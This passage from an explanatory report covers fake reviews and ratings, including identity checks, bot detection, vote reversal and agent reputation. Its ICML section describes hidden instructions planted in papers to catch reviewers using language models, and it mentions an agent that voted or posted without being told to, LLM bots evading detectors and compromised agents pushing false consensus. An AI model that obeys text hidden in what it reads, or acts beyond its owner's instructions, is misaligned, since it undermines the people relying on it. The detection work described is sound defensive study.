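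### Checking that a rater is a person

An employer can check identities more easily than an open project can. Requiring company accounts stops outsiders from joining a recognition scheme and employees from voting under several names. This rarely excludes new employees, because they usually get an account when they start. But contractors and customers without accounts can't rate anyone, and some employees may be less frank when the employer can see who rated whom.

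Public websites have no staff directory. One proposed substitute is a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. It works much like Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, and an issuer such as a government office acts as the intermediary. The holder has only one pseudonym on each site, so the site can refuse a second account. The pseudonym can differ from site to site, so two sites can't match their users.

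People still give up some privacy to use such credentials. The issuer may need identity documents or a body measurement such as an iris scan, and a leak could expose everyone who applied. The issuer also has to keep some record of past applicants, or people could apply twice. Within a site, a single pseudonym links everything a person does there, so someone who wants to discuss an illness and criticise their employer can't keep the two separate. People without documents may not get a credential.

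Identity rules may also discourage newcomers from rating. On eBay's Chinese site, ratings from buyers who had not verified their identity did not count towards a seller's reputation. Bolton and colleagues found that these buyers left feedback after 3.1% of purchases, compared with 15.0% for verified buyers. Unverified buyers may have cared less about the site anyway, but they also had less reason to leave a rating that would not count.

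None of these checks shows whether a person or an agent is using the account. Someone can pass a check and then connect an agent, as employees do when they link an assistant to Bonusly. One person can also connect many agents. The leaked Moltbook database implies an average of roughly 88 per owner.

A site can respond by counting owners instead of agents. If one person's hundred agents all upvote a post, the site records one vote. This doesn't help when a single agent votes on thousands of posts for its owner, so the site would also need a limit on votes per day. Counting owners also doesn't help if people rent out their credentials, and some probably would, given how many Facebook users were willing to review Amazon products in return for a refund.

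### Barring bots from receiving points

A recognition scheme can also bar agents from receiving recognition. In May 2026, Karma, a recognition app for Slack, stopped users from sending points to bots, apps or deleted accounts (Karma, 2026). The company said this would keep recognition "focused on real teammates" and its customers' figures clean. It did not say how many points bots had been receiving.

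The rule keeps bots out of the rankings and stops people from using them to collect points. It doesn't disadvantage new employees unless the software mistakes them for bots. But it covers only who may receive points, not whether a bot may give them or whether an employee may have an agent write the praise.

The rule also leaves open who deserves credit for an agent's work. If an employee's agent fixes a fault overnight, grateful colleagues can send points only to the employee. That may be fair if the employee gave the agent good instructions and checked the result. But a manager who takes the points as a measure of the employee's own skill could be badly misled.

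### Can reputation discipline an agent?

Unlike Karma, agent registries give agents reputations of their own. Hu and colleagues doubt that this can work, arguing that it depends on eight conditions. The rated party must keep the same identity, behave consistently, deal with people repeatedly, remember what happened and suffer from a bad record. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from seeing it punished, and a new identity must be expensive. Agents that are easily copied, altered or replaced can fail most of these conditions.

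Hu and colleagues cite Nowak and Sigmund's result that reputation can sustain cooperation only when the probability *q* of knowing the other party's reputation is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the person helped. If helping costs $2 and is worth $10, *q* must exceed 0.2. Cooperation can therefore last if traders know an agent's record 30% of the time. But if only half of those records still describe the software now running under the agent's name, traders have useful information only about 15% of the time, which is too low.

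Owners still have an interest in an agent's record, even if the agent doesn't. In the study by Mayzlin and colleagues, owners with more hotels to protect appeared to cheat less. Owners can switch off an agent that loses them customers, or give it better instructions. Similarly, a restaurant can replace its chef and keep its name, and diners still find its rating useful.

This requires both a name that the owner would lose something by abandoning and control over the agent. An owner who rents a model may not have that control, because the developer can change the model. Such a change may be why Potter and colleagues could not reproduce their own results on Gemini 3 Flash. The owner could therefore have a strong reason to protect a good record but be unable to keep the agent's behaviour the same.

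A registry could address this by showing a long record for the owner and a short one for the agent's current version. Owners would risk damaging their long record, and buyers could tell from the short one that the software had changed. However, owners might delay repairing a fault because the repaired version would have to start a new record. The registry would also need a way to detect unreported changes.

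Hu and colleagues would rely instead on controls that restrict and monitor an agent while it works. A travel-booking agent, for example, might have a spending limit that its operator can't remove. Such controls don't depend on the agent fearing punishment, and they can prevent a loss that a bad rating would only record afterwards. But they don't show which of two agents with the same permissions does better work. A buyer who needs a contract translated still has to test the agents or rely on someone who has.

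## Detecting manipulation, undoing it and punishing it

No rule about who may rate keeps out every false rating, so the people who run a system also have to find the ones that get through, undo their effects and decide whether to punish anyone.

Detecting AI-written text is a weak way to find fake reviews, because a paid reviewer can write in their own words and an honest customer may use AI. Links between accounts are harder to disguise. A seller can easily ask each reviewer for different wording, but has to recruit them in the same places as other sellers, so the same accounts can end up reviewing many sellers' products.

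### What shared reviewers reveal

In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues returned to the Amazon products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook, and to their competitors. They built a network linking two products if the same person had reviewed both. An ordinary product gets its reviews from Amazon's millions of customers, so it seldom shares many reviewers with another product. Products with bought reviews relied on the same small pool of people, so they formed tight clusters.

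Two measures of a product's place in the network were the most useful. The clustering coefficient shows how often a product's neighbours also share reviewers with each other. Eigenvector centrality is high when a product shares reviewers with other well-connected products. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

| Information used | Accuracy | Buyers of reviews caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
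|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Timing, star ratings and other metadata | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The network was barely more accurate than the metadata. Its main advantage is that it is harder to evade. A seller can change the timing of reviews by spreading them over several weeks, but to stay out of a cluster, the seller would need reviewers who never work for anyone else. Those reviewers would have to give up a steady supply of free products.

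False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real market than in the test. More than a third of the products in the study had bought reviews. If only 50 of 1,000 products had bought reviews, the network classifier would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag 153 others, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong. The true error rate is lower if some of the competitors were secretly buying reviews too.

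He and his colleagues would therefore rather lower a suspected seller's products in the search results than ban the seller. A mistaken ban is very costly, and a dishonest seller could try to get a rival banned by buying fake reviews for the rival's products. Demotion also targets the most durable benefit of a fake-review campaign, a higher position in the search results.

A platform can look for clusters without a list of known cheats. The researchers sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups. Two groups held only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those the classifier flagged for bought reviews. However, the classifier relied heavily on the same network measures as the sorting, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

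*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of a method that uses only public data with recruitment the researchers had observed separately in Facebook groups. The method found 92.2% of the known recruited reviewers. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had advertised in those groups. The researchers also estimate that about one in eight verified five-star reviews in a 2023 collection belongs to a pattern typical of recruitment. Honest reviews can fall within such a pattern, so this is not an estimate of how many reviews are fake. Regulators and journalists could use the method to check a platform's claims.

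Agents could weaken this approach by using separate accounts for each product, so that no two products share a reviewer. On Amazon, each account would still have to buy something. In the ERC-8004 registry, where a new wallet costs almost nothing, investigators had to look at who had funded the wallets. Xiong and colleagues also noticed that some reviewers gave long lists of agents the same scores and tags, and new wallets alone would not hide that pattern.

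### Spreading trust from known accounts

Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, had 14 full-time employees looking for fake accounts. They relied on user reports, but only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues built SybilRank, a program that uses the network's record of friendships both people accepted to choose which accounts the staff should check first.

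SybilRank starts by dividing a fixed amount of trust among accounts that staff have checked by hand. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends. After a small number of rounds, the program divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Accounts with few links to real users end up near the bottom.

Suppose 1,000 real users and 100 fakes have 20 friends each, and only 50 friendships connect a real user to a fake. The real users have 20,000 links, counting each user's friends separately. Once trust has spread evenly among them, about 50/20,000 of it, or 0.25%, reaches the fakes in each round. After ten rounds the fakes hold at most about 2.5% of the trust, although they make up 9% of the accounts. The program has to stop early because the fakes' share would eventually rise to 9%. The fakes gain nothing by befriending one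 another, because the program divides by the number of friends.

The researchers ran SybilRank on the 11 million accounts that Tuenti had in August 2011. They chose starting accounts in every community, so that an honest but isolated group would not look fake. They then inspected 100 randomly chosen accounts from each block of 50,000, starting at the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%.

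At these rates, staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes, versus roughly 10,300 if they relied on user reports. The program only ranked the accounts, and a person checked each one before suspending it. The researchers postponed judging very new users because having few friends would have made them look like fakes. They kept the number of fakes the program missed confidential.

Fake accounts that had befriended many real users could rank high in SybilRank. *Íntegro*, a later system, tries to predict which real users are likely to accept a fake's friend request and passes less trust through them. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank when Tuenti used it. Both systems predate agents that can hold friendly conversations from thousands of accounts at once.

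### Tests against more capable bots

Recent detection results depend heavily on how the bots behave. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined text, profile details and behaviour to identify bots that use language models, with 98.5% and 97.5% accuracy on two collections of accounts. One of its measures represents an account's history as a string of letters, with different letters for posts, reposts and replies. A compression program shrinks a repetitive string more than a varied one, which exposes bots that follow a routine.

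An agent that varies its routine would be harder to catch this way. The collections date from 2023 and 2024, but the human accounts in one of them came from sets that other researchers had compiled by 2019, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell older accounts from newer ones instead of people from bots.

*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 1,000 bots. Text-based and network-based detectors both became much less accurate when the bots also imitated the way people form connections. Real platforms also have private records, such as payment cards and internet addresses, which these bots did not have to disguise.

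On a platform where every account is supposed to be an agent, evidence of automation is not enough to show manipulation. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classified 115,232 of 174,458 agents, or 66%, as "puppets", meaning coordinated inauthentic accounts. The researchers inspected 200 of these by hand and agreed with 94% of the classifications. But most of the flags came from posts less than a second apart or from near-identical posts, either of which a single badly designed agent could produce. Only 27 agents triggered the test for many accounts posting in the same thread within five seconds.

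### How much a cluster proves

People can also act at the same time without coordinating, for example when news breaks and thousands share the same link. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculated when software can distinguish a coordinated group from such coincidences. For each pair of accounts, they measured how closely in time the two acted on the same items. They then shuffled the times to estimate the probability *p* that independent accounts would come as close. The pair's score is −ln *p* − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts and rises as coincidence becomes less plausible.

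For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, a standard fast test works when the group's average score is above

√*n*/(*k* − 1).

For software to find a group of 100 among 10,000 accounts, the group needs an average score of about 1.0, which corresponds to a typical *p* of about 0.13. A group of 20 needs 5.3, or a *p* of about 0.002, so small groups have to behave much more suspiciously to be found. An operator with many agents could also lower the score by having them act at less regular times.

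Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on 26 social media campaigns with coordinated accounts already labelled. It matched the labels better than earlier methods. However, it found unusually dense clusters in almost all the data, including data where it completely missed the campaign. When the researchers combined seven kinds of activity, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the suspicious group belonged to the campaign, depending on how they modelled coincidence. Banning the whole group would therefore have mostly punished people outside the campaign.

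The labels may also make the task look easier than it is. The simplest models of coincidence worked best, which suggests that the known campaigns did little to disguise their timing. Better-hidden campaigns may be missing from the data because nobody has found them.

### Reversing votes instead of banning voters

When evidence is this uncertain, a site can cancel the suspicious votes and leave the accounts alone. Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, runs an automated process that removes some votes every day, and staff remove others after investigating. According to Stack Overflow's *Why do I have a reputation change on my reputation page*, the most common reason for removing votes is that one user voted on many of another user's posts within a short time. The person who received the votes loses the points and sees an entry that says "voting corrected".

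Stack Overflow (2009) described the aim as "discouraging behaviors rather than the user", and promised not to ban or penalise anyone, though it might delete sock puppet accounts. Someone who votes repeatedly for one author may have found their answers helpful and read them all, and the author may not know about the votes. A mistaken ban could erase years of work, which is worse than the few points an author loses when votes are reversed by mistake. A ban also gives a cheat a reason to return under a new name, which is easy on a site with free accounts.

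But if a site only reverses false votes, a manipulator who fails loses almost nothing. If the site removes 90% of false votes, someone who wants ten extra votes can cast 100. This is tedious for a person but not for an agent, although so many votes would be easier to notice. Reversal may also come too late, because removing a false vote the next day leaves in place any real votes it has attracted.

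In *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021) looked for cheaters the site might have missed. They first read 1,697 posts in which users discussed cheating. The most common complaint was about voting rings, whose members upvote one another. Other complaints were about revenge downvotes and misused bounties. For example, someone could offer a bounty on a question so that friends would upvote it, and gain more points than the bounty used up.

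The researchers then wrote one program to find small groups of users who quickly answered each other's questions, and another to find sudden jumps in reputation. Stack Overflow had removed points from about 60–80% of the users these programs flagged. The rest may have been innocent or escaped notice. In some suspicious groups, the site had penalised only one or two members. Many users stayed active after losing points several times, which suggests that removing points does not by itself deter everyone.

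Moderators sometimes combine the two approaches. In a case that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote, a moderator deleted the account of a ring member who had contributed little except coordinated votes. The member's friends had made more useful contributions, so the moderator gave them a strong warning and took away the votes.

### How ICML caught reviewers who used AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chose much harsher penalties. In 2026 it assigned each reviewer one of two policies. Policy A banned all use of language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either, so everyone under it had agreed to the ban.

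Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers enforced the policy on using language models in reviews. They put hidden instructions in each paper's file for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer who wrote without AI would be extremely unlikely to use the same pair. A person checked every flagged review to make sure the reviewer had not simply mentioned finding the hidden text.

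The organisers found that 506 people had written 795 reviews that broke Policy A, about 1% of all the conference's reviews. Some of the conference's reviews were under Policy B, so the share under Policy A must have been higher. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because each paper's designated reviewer had broken the rule.

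The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at one in 10,000. But a flag shows only that the reviewer used a language model at some point. Some reviewers may have written their own opinion and asked a model to improve the wording. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The punishment was also uneven. Of the 506 reviewers, 108 were not the designated reviewer for an active submission, so no paper was rejected because of them. The other 398 each had a paper rejected, which also penalized their co-authors, whether or not those co-authors knew about the review. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says the conference may reject every paper on which an offending reviewer is an author, regardless of merit. This gives co-authors a reason to watch one another, but they usually can't see each other's confidential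 reviews.

The method mainly catches careless people. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instructions or rewrite the output. Hundreds of reviewers were caught even though the method was public for almost the entire review period. Nobody knows how many others the risk of detection deterred.

### Warnings, fines and lawsuits

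Review sites can warn customers directly. Yelp places alerts on the pages of businesses that it catches trying to buy reviews, and in 2025 Google promised the British competition regulator that it would do the same for British businesses. A warning can drive customers away from a business without a court case. Sites need strong evidence before posting one, because otherwise a competitor could trigger a warning by buying obviously fake reviews for a rival.

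The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect in October 2024, prohibits businesses from creating, buying or spreading fake reviews. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026), it also prohibits soliciting reviews from employees or relatives without disclosing the connection, and suppressing reviews because they are negative. The rule also bans fake followers or views that misrepresent someone's influence on social media.

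The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. If each fake review counts as one violation, a 1-in-2,700 chance of that fine would double the expected cost of the $19.37 Amazon review described earlier. So the rule could deter fake reviews even if the FTC rarely fined anyone, as long as sellers believed it might fine them.

On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. Inside Privacy calls the letters the agency's first public enforcement action under its Consumer Review Rule. They did not formally find that the companies had broken the law. The FTC did not name the companies, so customers could not know to avoid them, but the companies now knew that the FTC was watching.

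Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited fake reviews since April 2025. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

Platforms can also sue the people who connect sellers with reviewers. In 2022, Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. Closing a large group could affect hundreds of sellers at once, but administrators can open another group or move to a private messaging service.

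The evidence that these measures deter fraud is mostly indirect. Amazon's purge in March 2020 showed the effect of deleting reviews, not of threatening punishment. Hotel owners with more to lose appeared to cheat less, and some Amazon sellers passed up fake reviews that would have been profitable, but honesty could explain their restraint as well as fear of punishment could. A direct test would measure how often businesses bought reviews before and after a law or lawsuit, and compare the change with that in a similar group the law or lawsuit did not affect.

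### Who answers for an agent at work

The American and British laws protect consumers. The FTC's rule can apply when a company asks employees to praise its products without disclosing that they work there. A false award from one colleague to another does not mislead a customer, so it mostly falls outside these laws. Employment law may apply if false ratings lead to unfair pay or dismissal, but an employer usually has to write its own rules on who is responsible.

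Conferences hold the person who uses the AI responsible. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* makes reviewers "always responsible for the full content of their reviews" under both of the conference's policies. ICLR also holds authors and reviewers responsible for what their language models produce. An employer could apply the same principle to someone who asks an assistant to send an award through Bonusly. This is fair if the employee could have read the award before it was sent, and it gives them a reason to read it.

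The principle is harder to apply when nobody chose the individual award. If software sends praise in a manager's name whenever a deal closes, the manager may not know about each message and the recipient has done nothing wrong. Whoever set up the automation is better placed to correct it. If an agent uses a company-wide key, as Boomi's connector can, the record may not show which employee wanted the award.

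An employer could require a named owner for every agent and store the instruction that led to each rating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes attacks in which a few compromised agents push the rest towards a false consensus, and discusses mapping which agents influence which. Such a map could help an investigator trace several false ratings to their source instead of blaming the owner of each agent that repeated them.

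The employer also bears some responsibility. If an employee used an agent as the company intended and it cast a vote without being told to, much as the agent at Meta posted a reply, punishing the employee would make little sense. The people who gave the agent permission to vote would be more responsible.

Employers may also struggle to detect false awards just from patterns in who praises whom. People who work together every day are likely to praise one another often, so a healthy team can look much like a collusion ring. A manager can instead compare a sample of awards with the work they describe. Removing false points is easy, but if the points have already helped someone win a promotion, the employer also has to decide whether to reconsider the promotion.
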